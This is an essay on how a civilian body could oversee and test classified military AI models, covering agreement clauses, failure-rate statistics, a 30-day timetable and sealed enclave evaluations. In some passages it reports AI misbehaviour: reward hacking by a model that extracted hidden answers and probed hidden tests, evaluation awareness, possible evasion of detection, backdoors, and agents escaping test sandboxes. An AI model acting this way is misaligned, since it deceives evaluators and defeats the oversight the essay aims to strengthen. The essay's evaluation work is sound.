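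The supplement also lets a reasonable number of cleared Board staff observe the department's own safety reviews, with the same access as the reviewers. Staff could easily learn how carefully a programme office runs its acceptance tests by sitting in on them.

### Deadlines and drafts

Under the supplement, the department "will strive" to supply information on the date the Board's staff request, normally within 15 working days, or 20 if it is classified. Classified files take longer to check and send, but 20 working days is four weeks, and the Pentagon wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release. Under the same limit, an evaluator who asked for classified test records on release day might get them only two days before the model went into use.

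If an agency promises only that it "will strive" to meet a deadline, there is also nothing to enforce when the date passes. In DNFSB's *Policy Statement on Access to Information* (2025), the Board told its staff to seek original documents instead of summaries, and decided that any delayed reply would lead to a letter to the Secretary of Energy. The Secretary can leave that letter unanswered too. An AI agreement should therefore count silence after the deadline as a refusal, so that the oversight body can report it.

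An oversight body wants to see the office's draft test plans and safety cases while they are still easy to change, but officials may write less candidly if outsiders read their drafts. The supplement lets the Board's staff obtain draft directives through the department's normal comment system and gives the Board 90 days' notice of proposed regulations "as practicable". The memorandum itself does not cover deliberative material, the category that officials later used to justify withholding information. An AI agreement should list the documents the oversight body expects to need, including the results of failed tests.

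The body should send its draft reports to the office so that the office can point out factual mistakes. The Board's inspectors show their reports to site managers for comments on factual accuracy. The clause should give the office a few days to comment and leave the final text to the body. If the clause requires the office's "concurrence", the office can block the report.

### Who owns and classifies the results

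The supplement handles publication well. If the department wants to keep part of a Board document from the public, it has to identify the passage and the specific legal basis, and the Board makes the final decision. Under the NRC's information agreement, the agency that supplied non-public information must consent in writing before the other can release it. Requests from Congress also go back to the supplier. With the same rule in an AI agreement, the oversight body would refer a legislator who asked for its evidence to the programme office.

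The memorandum can give the civilian body ownership of its report, test questions and scores, and can require the office to mark secret passages individually. It cannot let the body declassify military secrets on its own authority. The test questions should be kept from the office, because a contractor could otherwise train the next version of the model to answer them. A clause under which the office "determines the classification of all results" encourages it to mark the whole report secret. The agreement should also preserve the right to challenge a marking. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, forbids officials to classify something to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment.

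### Payment

An oversight body can pay for evaluations from its own budget or charge the programme office through an interagency agreement. Charging makes sense when a test needs a lot of computing time, and it means the body does not have to predict how many models the military will buy. But a body that charges may come to depend on its customer. From 1990, NIST received about 30 to 40 per cent of its computer security funding from other agencies, mainly the Pentagon, according to OTA. At the time, NIST was supposed to be maintaining its own position against the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

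The body's own budget should cover at least its staff, so that the office can't end an evaluation by cancelling a payment. The office can provide computers, secure rooms and escorts. Agreements often make all work "subject to the availability of funds", and some wording like this is unavoidable because federal officials may not promise money that Congress has not provided. The two agencies can set aside the year's money before the first evaluation starts, so that the wording doesn't become an excuse to stop work.

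### Disputes and termination

Under the 2022 supplement, staff try to settle a dispute within 20 working days, or before the event it concerns. If they can't, they pass it to more senior managers. The Board and the Secretary can also talk directly at any time. The supplement provides for no outside arbiter and does not specify what happens to the disputed information in the meantime. In 2026, the department kept it. The 1989 memorandum did cover the interim, but it favoured the NSA by requiring NIST to stop work.

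The rule on access during a dispute may matter more than the choice of arbiter, since the side that benefits from delay has little reason to settle. Programme offices can fairly object to granting access before the dispute is resolved, because disclosure cannot be reversed. Limiting interim access to people already on the access list would reduce that risk. The agreement could then require the Secretary to sign any continuing refusal personally, so that a junior official could not prolong it by doing nothing.

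An arbiter is hard to find. The Justice Department can advise on legal disputes between agencies, but it sided against GAO in a 1988 opinion. The President outranks both sides but also commands the military. A report to the relevant committees of Congress is probably the most an agreement can offer, and only if the law lets the oversight body send one without permission.

The notice period for ending these agreements is 30 days in the NRC's 2016 memorandum with the Pentagon, 90 days in the Board's and six months in the 1989 memorandum. A short period makes agencies more willing to sign, but it also lets an office leave before an evaluation is finished, so evaluations already under way should be completed. The 2022 text also requires a review at least every two years. DNFSB's *MOUs with DOE*, a web page updated in February 2026, listed only the original documents. The agencies may have reviewed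 them and changed nothing, but a clause requiring the agencies to publish the outcome would have shown whether the reviews took place.

### Illustrative terms for an AI programme

The following terms are illustrative, and no agency has adopted them. They are written for an office that runs targeting models like the invented launcher-spotter, and they assume that a statute gives the oversight body a right of access. Without such a statute, the office could withdraw from all the terms.

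| Clause | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose and legal basis | The oversight body evaluates covered systems under [statute]. Nothing here narrows its right of access. The programme office decides whether to field a system. |
| Systems covered | Any model whose output helps a person or weapon to find, select or strike a target. The office sends an updated list each month. |
| Who decides | The oversight body decides whether a system is covered. The office may dispute the decision. |
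| Clearances and access lists | The office reserves four places on each programme's access list. It may reject a person only for a specific security reason, in writing, within ten working days. |
| Notice | The body gives ten working days' notice of a planned evaluation, or one day's after an accident or an unreported change. On receiving notice, the office preserves the current model and its logs. |
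| Weights, logs and staff | The body runs its own tests on the deployed version in the office's secure facility, reads the logs directly and decides who attends interviews. The office puts matching duties in its contracts. |
| Deadlines | The office answers requests within five working days. Silence counts as a refusal. |
| Drafts | The office supplies draft test plans, draft safety cases and failed results. It has five working days to correct facts in the body's draft report. The body decides the final text. |
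| Results | The body owns its questions, scores and report. The office marks each secret passage and gives the legal basis within ten working days. The body may challenge any marking. |
| Payment | The body pays its staff. The office provides computing time, secure rooms and escorts, and sets aside the money at the start of each financial year. |
| Disputes | The head of the body and the deputy secretary have ten working days to agree. Staff on the access list keep their access unless the Secretary personally refuses it in writing. The body reports any refusal to the named committees of Congress. |
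| Review and termination | The agencies review these terms every year and publish the outcome. Either may leave on six months' notice, copied to the same committees. Evaluations in progress continue, and the body keeps its records. |

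## Evaluating a classified model step by step

Once an agreement like this is in force, the oversight body can start testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in the input can alter a model's output, and frequent updates make it hard to generalise from any one result. Evaluators can still estimate how often one version of a model fails at one task under stated conditions, and a commander needs to know that failure rate before relying on the model.

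### The question and the version

The evaluators and the programme office first write down what they want to know. "Is the model accurate?" is too vague, as the invented launcher-spotting example showed when the office truthfully reported 98 per cent accuracy. A better question would be "In daylight drone footage of snowy terrain, what share of launchers does the model miss, and what share of its flags are wrong?" If the office also wants to know how analysts cope with the flags, the question should state how long they have to check each one.

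The office should also write down its limit on errors before the test. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends that agencies write such limits into prototype contracts as acceptable failure rates. The advice is sound, though Apollo has an interest in the matter because it carries out AI evaluations itself.

The evaluators then record exactly what they are testing. A hash of the weights identifies only that file, so the record should also include the model's instructions, alert threshold, tools and data connections, including any store of documents it searches. It should list each type of computer that will run the model, because engineers may compress or convert the weights to fit a smaller machine. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the rules for operational tests of AI, tells testers to consider the effects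 of these changes.

### Levels of access

With "black-box" access, evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the model's internal calculations, along with the ability to train it further, and "white-box" for a full view. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs, instructions, document stores and records of tool use, but not the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs, documentation and training details in a separate category, "outside-the-box". An agreement that promises "grey-box access" could therefore mean very different things, so it should list what evaluators will have access to.

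| What evaluators get | What they can find | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Error rates and obvious unsafe behaviour | Rare failures and hidden triggers |
| A version without refusals, and its written reasoning | Whether a poor score reflects inability or a refusal | Abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out |
| The probability of each output, some internal signals and further training | Better estimates of error rates, and some hidden abilities | Behaviour visible only in the full internal calculations |
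| Weights and all internal calculations | Some behaviour that no question would reveal | How people use the system |
| Logs, instructions, document stores and tool records | What the system did in service, and what has changed | Events that nobody logged |
| Training records and staff interviews | Shortcuts, failed tests and known weaknesses | Whatever staff do not know or will not say |

Evaluators can measure how many launchers the model misses from questions and answers alone. They need logs to discover that analysts approve most flags within seconds. They would want the weights if they suspected a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. For example, someone who tampered with the training images could teach the model to ignore any vehicle with a certain mark. According to Charnock and colleagues, black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors because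 nobody can try every possible input.

Deeper access also gives a malicious or careless evaluator more to leak. Charnock and colleagues suggest light access for minor updates, moderate access for large gains in ability, and full access for cases such as a deployment decision that depends on the results. By that standard, evaluators should have full access to a targeting model when the military first fields it. They can limit the risk of leaks by working on the office's own secure computers.

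Even leading evaluators of commercial models usually get less. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a version without safeguards, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR used the models online and did not hold the weights. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR stated that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

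### The test setting and the model's full ability

The evaluators should run the model on an isolated copy of the system, with simulated versions of its tools. If the model can redirect a drone in the real system, it should be able to redirect a simulated one in the copy. Apollo Research recommends that operational testing start with unclassified information and few permissions, then move gradually towards higher stakes. If something worrying happens, the model goes back to the laboratory.

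The manual calls for an independent test set that testers do not share with the developers. It must contain no examples from the training data and include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The evaluators should also add some cases with known answers to check that their scoring software detects mistakes.

Evaluators may then need two kinds of test. To measure reliability, they test the model exactly as analysts will use it. To measure what it could do if someone misused it or made a small change to it, they try to bring out its full ability by removing refusals, improving the instructions, allowing several attempts or training it further. A cyber model that succeeds once in 20 attempts may be dangerous if an attacker can try 20 times, but it would be a poor tool for a defender who needs the right answer on the first try. The evaluators should report the two results separately, because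 a score from heavily adjusted instructions would overstate how well the model works in ordinary use.

### How many passes are enough

A short run of successes proves little. If a model fails on 1 per cent of trials, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance that it passes N trials in a row is 0.99^N. It would pass 100 in a row 37 per cent of the time. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, evaluators need a run so long that a model at that limit would complete it less than 5 per cent of the time. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, give the general formula:

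N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Here c is the required confidence and p is the failure rate that the evaluators want to rule out. With c = 0.95 and p = 0.01, N is 298.1, so the model must pass 299 trials without a failure. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, it must pass 2,995. At this confidence level, N is roughly three divided by p.

To judge how precise a measured miss rate is, evaluators have to count the launchers in the test. The office's desert test covered 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 were launchers. The model missed five launchers, or 10 per cent, but with so few in the test, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 per cent. The other 9,950 vehicles put the false-alarm rate between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent, but they can't be used to estimate the miss rate. For the office to claim a miss rate below 1 per cent, the model would have to find 299 launchers out of 299.

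Each failure increases the number of trials evaluators need. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI trained by trial and error on a simulated task, calculates this number for a weaker claim, a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. Evaluators need 45 trials if there are no failures, 77 if there is one, 105 if there are two and 132 if there are three. For the 1 per cent limit at 95 per cent confidence, the same method gives 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one and 628 with two.

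Before testing starts, the evaluators must decide how many failures to allow. If they add more trials whenever the model fails, it gets several chances to pass, and their real confidence is below 95 per cent.

A test that allows no failures is also harsh on a fairly good model. One that fails on 0.5 per cent of trials, half the limit, would complete 299 without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. If the evaluators expect some failures, they can plan a longer test with an equation that follows from the confidence interval in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026):

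n = z²p / d²

In this equation p is the expected failure rate, d is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With an expected rate of 0.5 per cent and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, the test needs about 770 trials.

### Why battle strains the assumptions

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that they represent the conditions of real use. Drone footage can easily violate the first assumption. Suppose the evaluators take 300 frames from ten clips, each showing one launcher. The frames in a clip share the same vehicle, light and camera angle, so the model may get them all right or all wrong. The test then has effectively only ten trials, and ten passes support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26 per cent.

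Failures also tend to cluster during operation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that conditions can keep giving software inputs from a range where it fails, as when an aircraft flies into worsening turbulence. A targeting model might work for weeks and then make dozens of mistakes during one snowstorm. Evaluators should therefore count separate occasions instead of individual frames, and report whether the failures clustered.

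A long run of passes can reduce confidence. Salako and Zhao describe an assessor who starts 75 per cent confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and needs to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. The assessor reasons as cautiously as the evidence allows and accepts that the trials may not be independent. As passes accumulate, confidence rises and then falls, because a very long run of passes might also mean that the tests are too easy or that nobody is noticing the failures. This result depends on worst-case assumptions, but it is a good reason to include difficult cases.

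Making the trials representative is probably harder, because the enemy can change the conditions. If opponents realise that drones are finding their launchers, they may cover the launchers with netting, build decoys or move only at night. Earlier footage would then no longer represent the task. Field data also suffers from noise and faulty equipment, and AI models often respond to it in brittle ways that theory explains poorly, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force.

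Evaluators can partly correct an unrepresentative test set by weighting the results. In the invented case, the model missed 10 per cent of launchers in the desert and 40 per cent in snow. If planners expect 70 per cent of launcher sightings in desert and 30 per cent in snow, the expected miss rate is (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 40), or 19 per cent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that labelling existing cases more precisely is easier than building a new representative set. But weighting cannot produce a result for night-time if nobody has any night footage.

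The figure of 299 is best treated as a minimum. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use the formula only as a rule of thumb, because some cases are harder than others.

### Stating the result and setting the triggers

A useful report of the snow test might include a few sentences that a commander could act on without knowing any statistics: "The model missed 20 of 50 launchers, or 40 per cent. If the sightings were independent, the true rate is probably between 26 and 55 per cent. We did not test it at night or against decoys." The report should also give the number of false alarms, the model version, the scoring rule and the reason for discarding any trial.

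The evaluators need to be more careful when they look for dangerous behaviour, such as deliberate underperformance or attempts to disable monitoring, because it may exist even if they don't find it. Apollo Research therefore recommends that they also test whether operators can contain and switch off the model if such behaviour appears.

Before the model enters service, the two agencies should agree which changes will trigger another test, including new weights, tools, sensors or regions. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which summarises a paper by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, likewise calls for a new hazard analysis before a military system moves to a new operational context.

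Performance in the field can be another trigger. In the desert test, 45 of the model's 244 flags were launchers, so 200 similar flags should include about 37. If reviewers check 200 flags and find fewer than 20 launchers, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. In the snowy region they would expect only about ten, so this trigger would probably catch the change even if nobody had reported it. Having fewer launchers in the area might also set it off, but the evaluators would want to know about that too.

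### Fitting the work into 30 days

The Pentagon wants to be able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves 20 to 22 working days for testing, writing the report and getting a reply. According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Testing alone would therefore take nearly the whole period. In practice, outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

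Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, build special test software or rerun failed tests. An oversight body with a 30-day limit therefore has to do most of that work before the model comes out. The following timetable is illustrative and allows five working days for factual corrections, as in the sample agreement.

| Time | Work |
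|---|---|
| Before release | Clear the staff, prepare the secure room, label the footage, agree the question and the limits, and try out the automated tests on the current model. Get any results from CAISI or the developer on the unreleased version. |
| Days 1–2 | Record the version, load it on the isolated system and check that the tests run. |
| Days 3–5 | Run the automated tests and compare the results with the current model's. |
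| Days 6–12 | Try to bring out the model's full ability, and examine whatever is new. |
| Days 13–16 | Have analysts use it on recorded footage, and test whether they can stop it. |
| Days 17–19 | Rerun doubtful results. |
| Days 20–21 | Write the draft report. |
| Days 22–28 | The office checks the draft for factual mistakes. |
| Days 29–30 | Finish the report. The office decides, and the evaluators confirm which version it is fielding. |

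The evaluators will not have time to invent a test for an unexpected ability, and probably not to search the weights thoroughly for hidden triggers. They may also have to drop the claim of a failure rate below 0.1 per cent wherever people are involved, because it requires about 3,000 trials. A computer can score 3,000 images quickly, but an analyst who needs two minutes for each flag would take about 10 hours to review 299 flags and 100 hours to review 3,000. Finding 3,000 launchers filmed on separate occasions may be impossible however much time the evaluators have.

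If the deadline arrives before the evaluators finish testing, their report should list the untested conditions. The office could then field the model only in the desert, for example, while the evaluators finish the snow tests. It could also ignore the gap, but it would know which results were missing.

Charnock and colleagues warn that during longer tests, the developer may keep changing an unreleased model while the evaluators work on it. Pre-release results save time only if the released version is close to the one tested, so the comparison on days 3 to 5 should include some of the earlier tests.

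### How an evaluation goes wrong

The military may field a different version from the one the evaluators tested. In September 2026, Vincent reported, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that all work on Maven had moved from Anthropic's models to others months earlier. The platform kept its name, but any test done before the switch was of a system that used a different model. The Decoder described a plan to train copies of commercial models on classified data. Under that plan, the copy in service would also differ from the one CAISI tested.

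A mismatched hash shows that the model has been swapped, provided the evaluators compute the hash from the running system and not from a stored file. They can also run a fixed set of images through the fielded system and compare its outputs with the laboratory results. Cryptographic methods can provide similar assurance while revealing less about the model.

A language model may also behave differently when its input suggests that it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research had raised a similar concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might partly reflect awareness of the tests. Signs include remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, a large gap between its results in artificial and realistic settings, and a score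 that jumps after a little further training.

Even if none of these signs appears, the evaluators may have missed a problem. METR warned that if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, they might have learned to evade detection. It added that ordinary tests before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. For a military model, the most practical check is to compare the test results with logs of ordinary use, which is another reason to write log access into the agreement.

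Sometimes the score depends mostly on how the evaluators count. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. In some of the software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. It extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, for instance, or exploited its submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR's estimate changed enormously with the treatment of these attempts:

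| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, METR's standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, along with the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR was right to publish all three figures, since anyone who saw only one would have misjudged how much the test had established.

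A similar dispute could arise over the launcher-spotting model if the office argued that ten of the 20 launchers the model missed in the snow were too well hidden for any human to see. Excluding them would lower the miss rate from 40 per cent to 25 per cent. Either rule may be defensible, but the evaluators should choose one before the test and also report the result under the other. They should do the same for the alert threshold. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge that setting a threshold after seeing the results can make a system look more reliable than it is.

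In the worst case, a test reaches live systems. Test environments at the leading AI companies failed to contain their models in Anthropic's three cybersecurity incidents and in the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, all disclosed in July 2026. A similar mistake on a military network could affect an ally's computers or a real drone. The signs that a test has reached live systems are unexpected outgoing traffic and new accounts or altered files outside the test environment.

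Before loading the model, the evaluators should therefore check the system's isolation themselves by trying to reach the outside world from it. Someone who is not running the test should watch the traffic and have the authority to stop the test. A programme office may reasonably refuse to let an outside team test a capable cyber model until the team has passed such a check, and the oversight body should be willing to submit to one.

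### Do civilians know enough about war?

Civilian engineers may not know what a launcher looks like under netting, or how an analyst works after ten hours on shift, so they would probably choose unrealistic tests if they worked alone. The National Academies concluded that testing AI requires much closer and more continuous cooperation among designers, testers and operators than traditional testing does. Its committee also heard that requirements should reflect users' needs, but that requirements are hard to write down when each update can change a system's performance.

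The remedy is to divide the work between military operators and civilian evaluators. The operators can define the task, label the footage and use the model in trials. The evaluators can choose the sample, keep the test questions secret, run the model and calculate the results. Two officers from outside the programme should label each image independently, because an office that supplied all the labels could influence the score. If the officers often disagree about what is a launcher, no one can measure the model's accuracy very precisely.

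Military testers have gaps in their own knowledge. The manual covers AI in special access programmes but excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until the procedures for testing them mature. The guidebook leaves the problems of testing generative AI to later editions. As issued, the two documents would therefore help with a conventional image model such as the launcher-spotter but give much less guidance on the language models in Maven, the kind that CAISI and METR have been evaluating. The experts' paper summarised by CNAS recommends that governments coordinate military testing with civilian standards and tools.

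Civilians will still have to rely on the military for some judgements, such as how an enemy is likely to respond. The report should identify these judgements so that readers can distinguish them from conclusions based on the tests.

### Does testing cost too much time?

Michael told reporters that the leading model changes "every month", and perhaps every week. If so, an evaluation that takes three weeks may cover a model that users no longer want. The National Academies also warned that applying the requirements process for traditional hardware to AI would cause unnecessary delays.

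But Michael's point also weakens the case for hurrying. If the lead changes every month, troops who wait three weeks are using a model that was among the best a few weeks earlier, so they usually lose little. They could lose much more by taking a model with an unknown weakness into a new region. The argument for speed is stronger when the current model has a dangerous fault that the new one fixes. The evaluators should therefore run the same tests on both models, since a flawed new model may still be safer than the one in use.

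The time also depends on the supplier. New AI companies reported that the Pentagon had cut the time it takes to bring them onto secret and top-secret networks from 18 months or longer to less than three months, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, a Reuters-based report. For a new supplier, the evaluators could do most of their work while the office completed that process, adding little or no delay. An established supplier may have a new model ready within days, so preparation before release matters most.

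Testing also needs experienced analysts, who are probably scarce during a war, so the office should save them for testing new tasks or large changes. If it fields a model in an emergency and tests it afterwards, it needs to keep logs from the first day, because the evaluators could not otherwise reconstruct how the model performed before they arrived.

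## Checking a model without seeing its secrets

A programme office could agree that its model should be tested and still refuse to admit evaluators, because inspection can leak secrets. Someone with full access could copy the weights, extract traces of classified training data, or reveal that the model misses launchers in snow. The oversight body also has to keep its test questions secret from the office and its contractors. Arms control negotiators faced the same problem at chemical plants and plutonium stores, and some of their solutions now have counterparts in software.

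### Hiding part of the site

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. The inspectors work under managed access, which means they agree to limits that let them answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets the host remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host can limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It can also open only some of its buildings, provided the inspectors choose which.

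In return, the host must allow as much access as it can and may not use secrecy to conceal a breach. When it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way, such as by lifting part of a cover or letting them look into a room from the doorway.

An AI agreement could borrow most of this. The office could black out place names in the logs and let evaluators choose which days to read. If it refused to show the training footage, it would have to offer something else, such as a count of images by region and season. But logging off the computers would hide what an AI inspector has come to examine. The treaty also lets the host wait up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before admitting them to the site, which is plenty of time to replace a model.

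These rules seem never to have been tested in a real dispute. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) described such a request as "uncharted territory".

### A box with three lights

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA explored how to put surplus plutonium from the two countries' weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. Some of this plutonium was still in classified forms, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others make a bomb. The inspectors therefore could not see the detailed measurements that would normally show what was in a container.

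Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the working group first looked for an instrument that could measure freely without picking up secrets, but found none. The group settled on an "information barrier". Instruments inside a closed system take full measurements, a computer compares them with agreed thresholds, and the inspectors see only whether the item passed.

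Engineers at Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory, built a prototype called the AVNG under a contract with American laboratories. It shows a green light for yes or a red light for no on each of three questions about a sealed canister: whether it contains plutonium, whether it contains more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, and whether it contains less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, as weapons material does.

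*AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues) explains how inspectors could come to trust the lights. The machine has an open mode for unclassified items, which shows all the measurements on a monitor, and a secure mode, which shows only the lights. Inspectors can check the lights against known items in open mode, but this helps only if the machine works identically in both modes. The measuring computer therefore gets no signal about which mode is on, and data can flow only from it to the control computer.

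The laboratory demonstrated the machine over three days in June 2009. In *AVNG System Demonstration*, Kondratov, Livke and colleagues describe tests on reference canisters holding known amounts of plutonium. The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area and watched each morning's work on video that afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and telephoned to ask the operators to "smile and wave at the camera". The lights showed the correct result every time, and the machine shut down when staff opened a door in secure mode or cut the power. But the team never tested a classified item, and instead simulated one by filling in the groove that marked a canister as unclassified.

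Nobody has used the system for an actual inspection. The three parties drafted a model agreement but never brought it into force. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) concludes that political support ran out before they had finished the technical and legal work. Shea, however, thinks the legal side was essentially ready and blames the new Bush and Putin administrations. An unofficial estimate put the running cost at $10 million a year.

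The parties had also not settled how to trust the equipment. If the IAEA supplied an instrument, the host would examine it by undisclosed methods and might never return it. The IAEA would have to make sure that nobody had tampered with any instrument it got back. The parties agreed in principle to design, build and test the equipment together. Britain and Norway later studied information barriers too, in what the UK government called the first such research by a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state.

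Even three green lights would have shown only that a canister held weapons-grade plutonium, not that anyone had dismantled a weapon, because the working group had decided not to try to verify that an item came from a warhead.

### Taking material out for submarines

The model agreement would have kept plutonium under monitoring indefinitely, with few exceptions, while ordinary IAEA safeguards are more permissive. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* explains that Article 14 of the standard agreement lets a country without nuclear weapons suspend normal safeguards on material for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, once it has made a separate arrangement with the agency. The exception does not cover explosives. Italy and Germany were instrumental in getting it into the standard agreement in the early 1970s, according to InDepthNews.

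No country has yet concluded such an arrangement, though Australia, Brazil and South Korea are in talks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Verification is difficult because a submarine carries its fuel out of inspectors' reach for long periods. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the agency needs technical means to confirm that all the uranium that left harbour is still there when the submarine returns, as quoted in The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns*. Governments also disagree about who should approve the terms. China wants all member states to decide, while the United States says the IAEA can negotiate directly with the country concerned. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*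 (2026), Britain promised that Australia's arrangement will go to the agency's board.

A programme office might want a similar exception so that it can take a tested model out of oversight for a secret operation. The agreement could allow this if a named official approves it, the office records the model's hash beforehand, and the evaluators retest the model by a set date. The check when the model returns would be weaker than Grossi's, because the evaluators could not tell from a matching hash what the office had done with other copies.

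### Where the test and the model meet

A hash can also serve as a commitment, because an office that has handed over the hash of its weights cannot later substitute another file unnoticed. The hash does not reveal the weights, but if the office uses a public model, someone could identify it by hashing the public file and comparing the results. The office can prevent this by hashing the weights together with a secret random number.

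The two sides can then run the test on the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Both sides need to know which software is running there, since a malicious program could copy their files. They can check this through a process called attestation. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key, and publishes certificates that let anyone verify the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software and signs the results. Each side compares these hashes with those of the software it approved, and sends its files only if they match.

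In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's servers and tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model, compressed to fit, on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. It scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, against 58.9 per cent for the fuller version on a graphics processor (GPU), so a signed result for one would not describe the other accurately. Their headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU testing understates the difference because it compares ordinary processors with GPUs before adding the cost of the enclave. By their prices, 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, 48 times the $0.12 on the GPU. They expect enclaves on GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times.

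GPU enclaves have since had a more realistic trial. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with secret questions from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had processed before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit evaluator, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private test of harmful content. A 2024 pilot with Britain's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of biology data.

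The 2026 pilot involved real secrets on both sides, but it required considerable trust in Google. An enclave's security depends on the computer's owner and the chip manufacturer not colluding. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and verified the attestation. Some of its code was also closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Those terms are reasonable for partners testing a method, but a suspicious inspector could not accept them from a programme office.

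### A sealed test of the launcher-spotter

In the invented case, the oversight body wants to keep secret its footage of 10,000 vehicles in the snow. The office wants to protect the model's weights and exact error rates. They agree that the enclave will output only whether the model finds at least 80 per cent of the launchers and whether at least one in ten of its flags is correct.

| Step | What happens | Who must trust what |
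|---|---|---|
| Commit | The office gives the body a hash of the weights. The body gives the office a hash of the footage and correct answers. | The body trusts the office to have chosen the model it really uses. The office trusts the body's answers to be correct. |
| Agree the program | Both sides read the test program and build it from its source code. | Each trusts its own engineers to notice a leak. |
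| Start the enclave | The chip signs a list of the software, and each side checks it. | Both trust the chip manufacturer. The body also trusts that the office, which has the machine in its building, cannot break into it. |
| Rehearse | The program runs a public model on public footage and displays every result. | Both trust their reading of the code, which should treat secret files in the same way. |
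| Load the secrets | Each side encrypts its files for the enclave. The program checks them against the hashes. | Both trust the encryption and the program. |
| Run and sign | The program scores the model, releases two answers with a signature and the hashes, and erases the files. | The body trusts the signature. The office trusts the body to protect the two answers. |

Both answers would be no, because the model found only 60 per cent of the launchers in the snow and about one in 21 of its flags was correct. Both would have been yes on the original desert footage.

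The rehearsal serves the same purpose as the AVNG's open mode. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. An office with a 30-day deadline would therefore need to finish the program before the model arrives.

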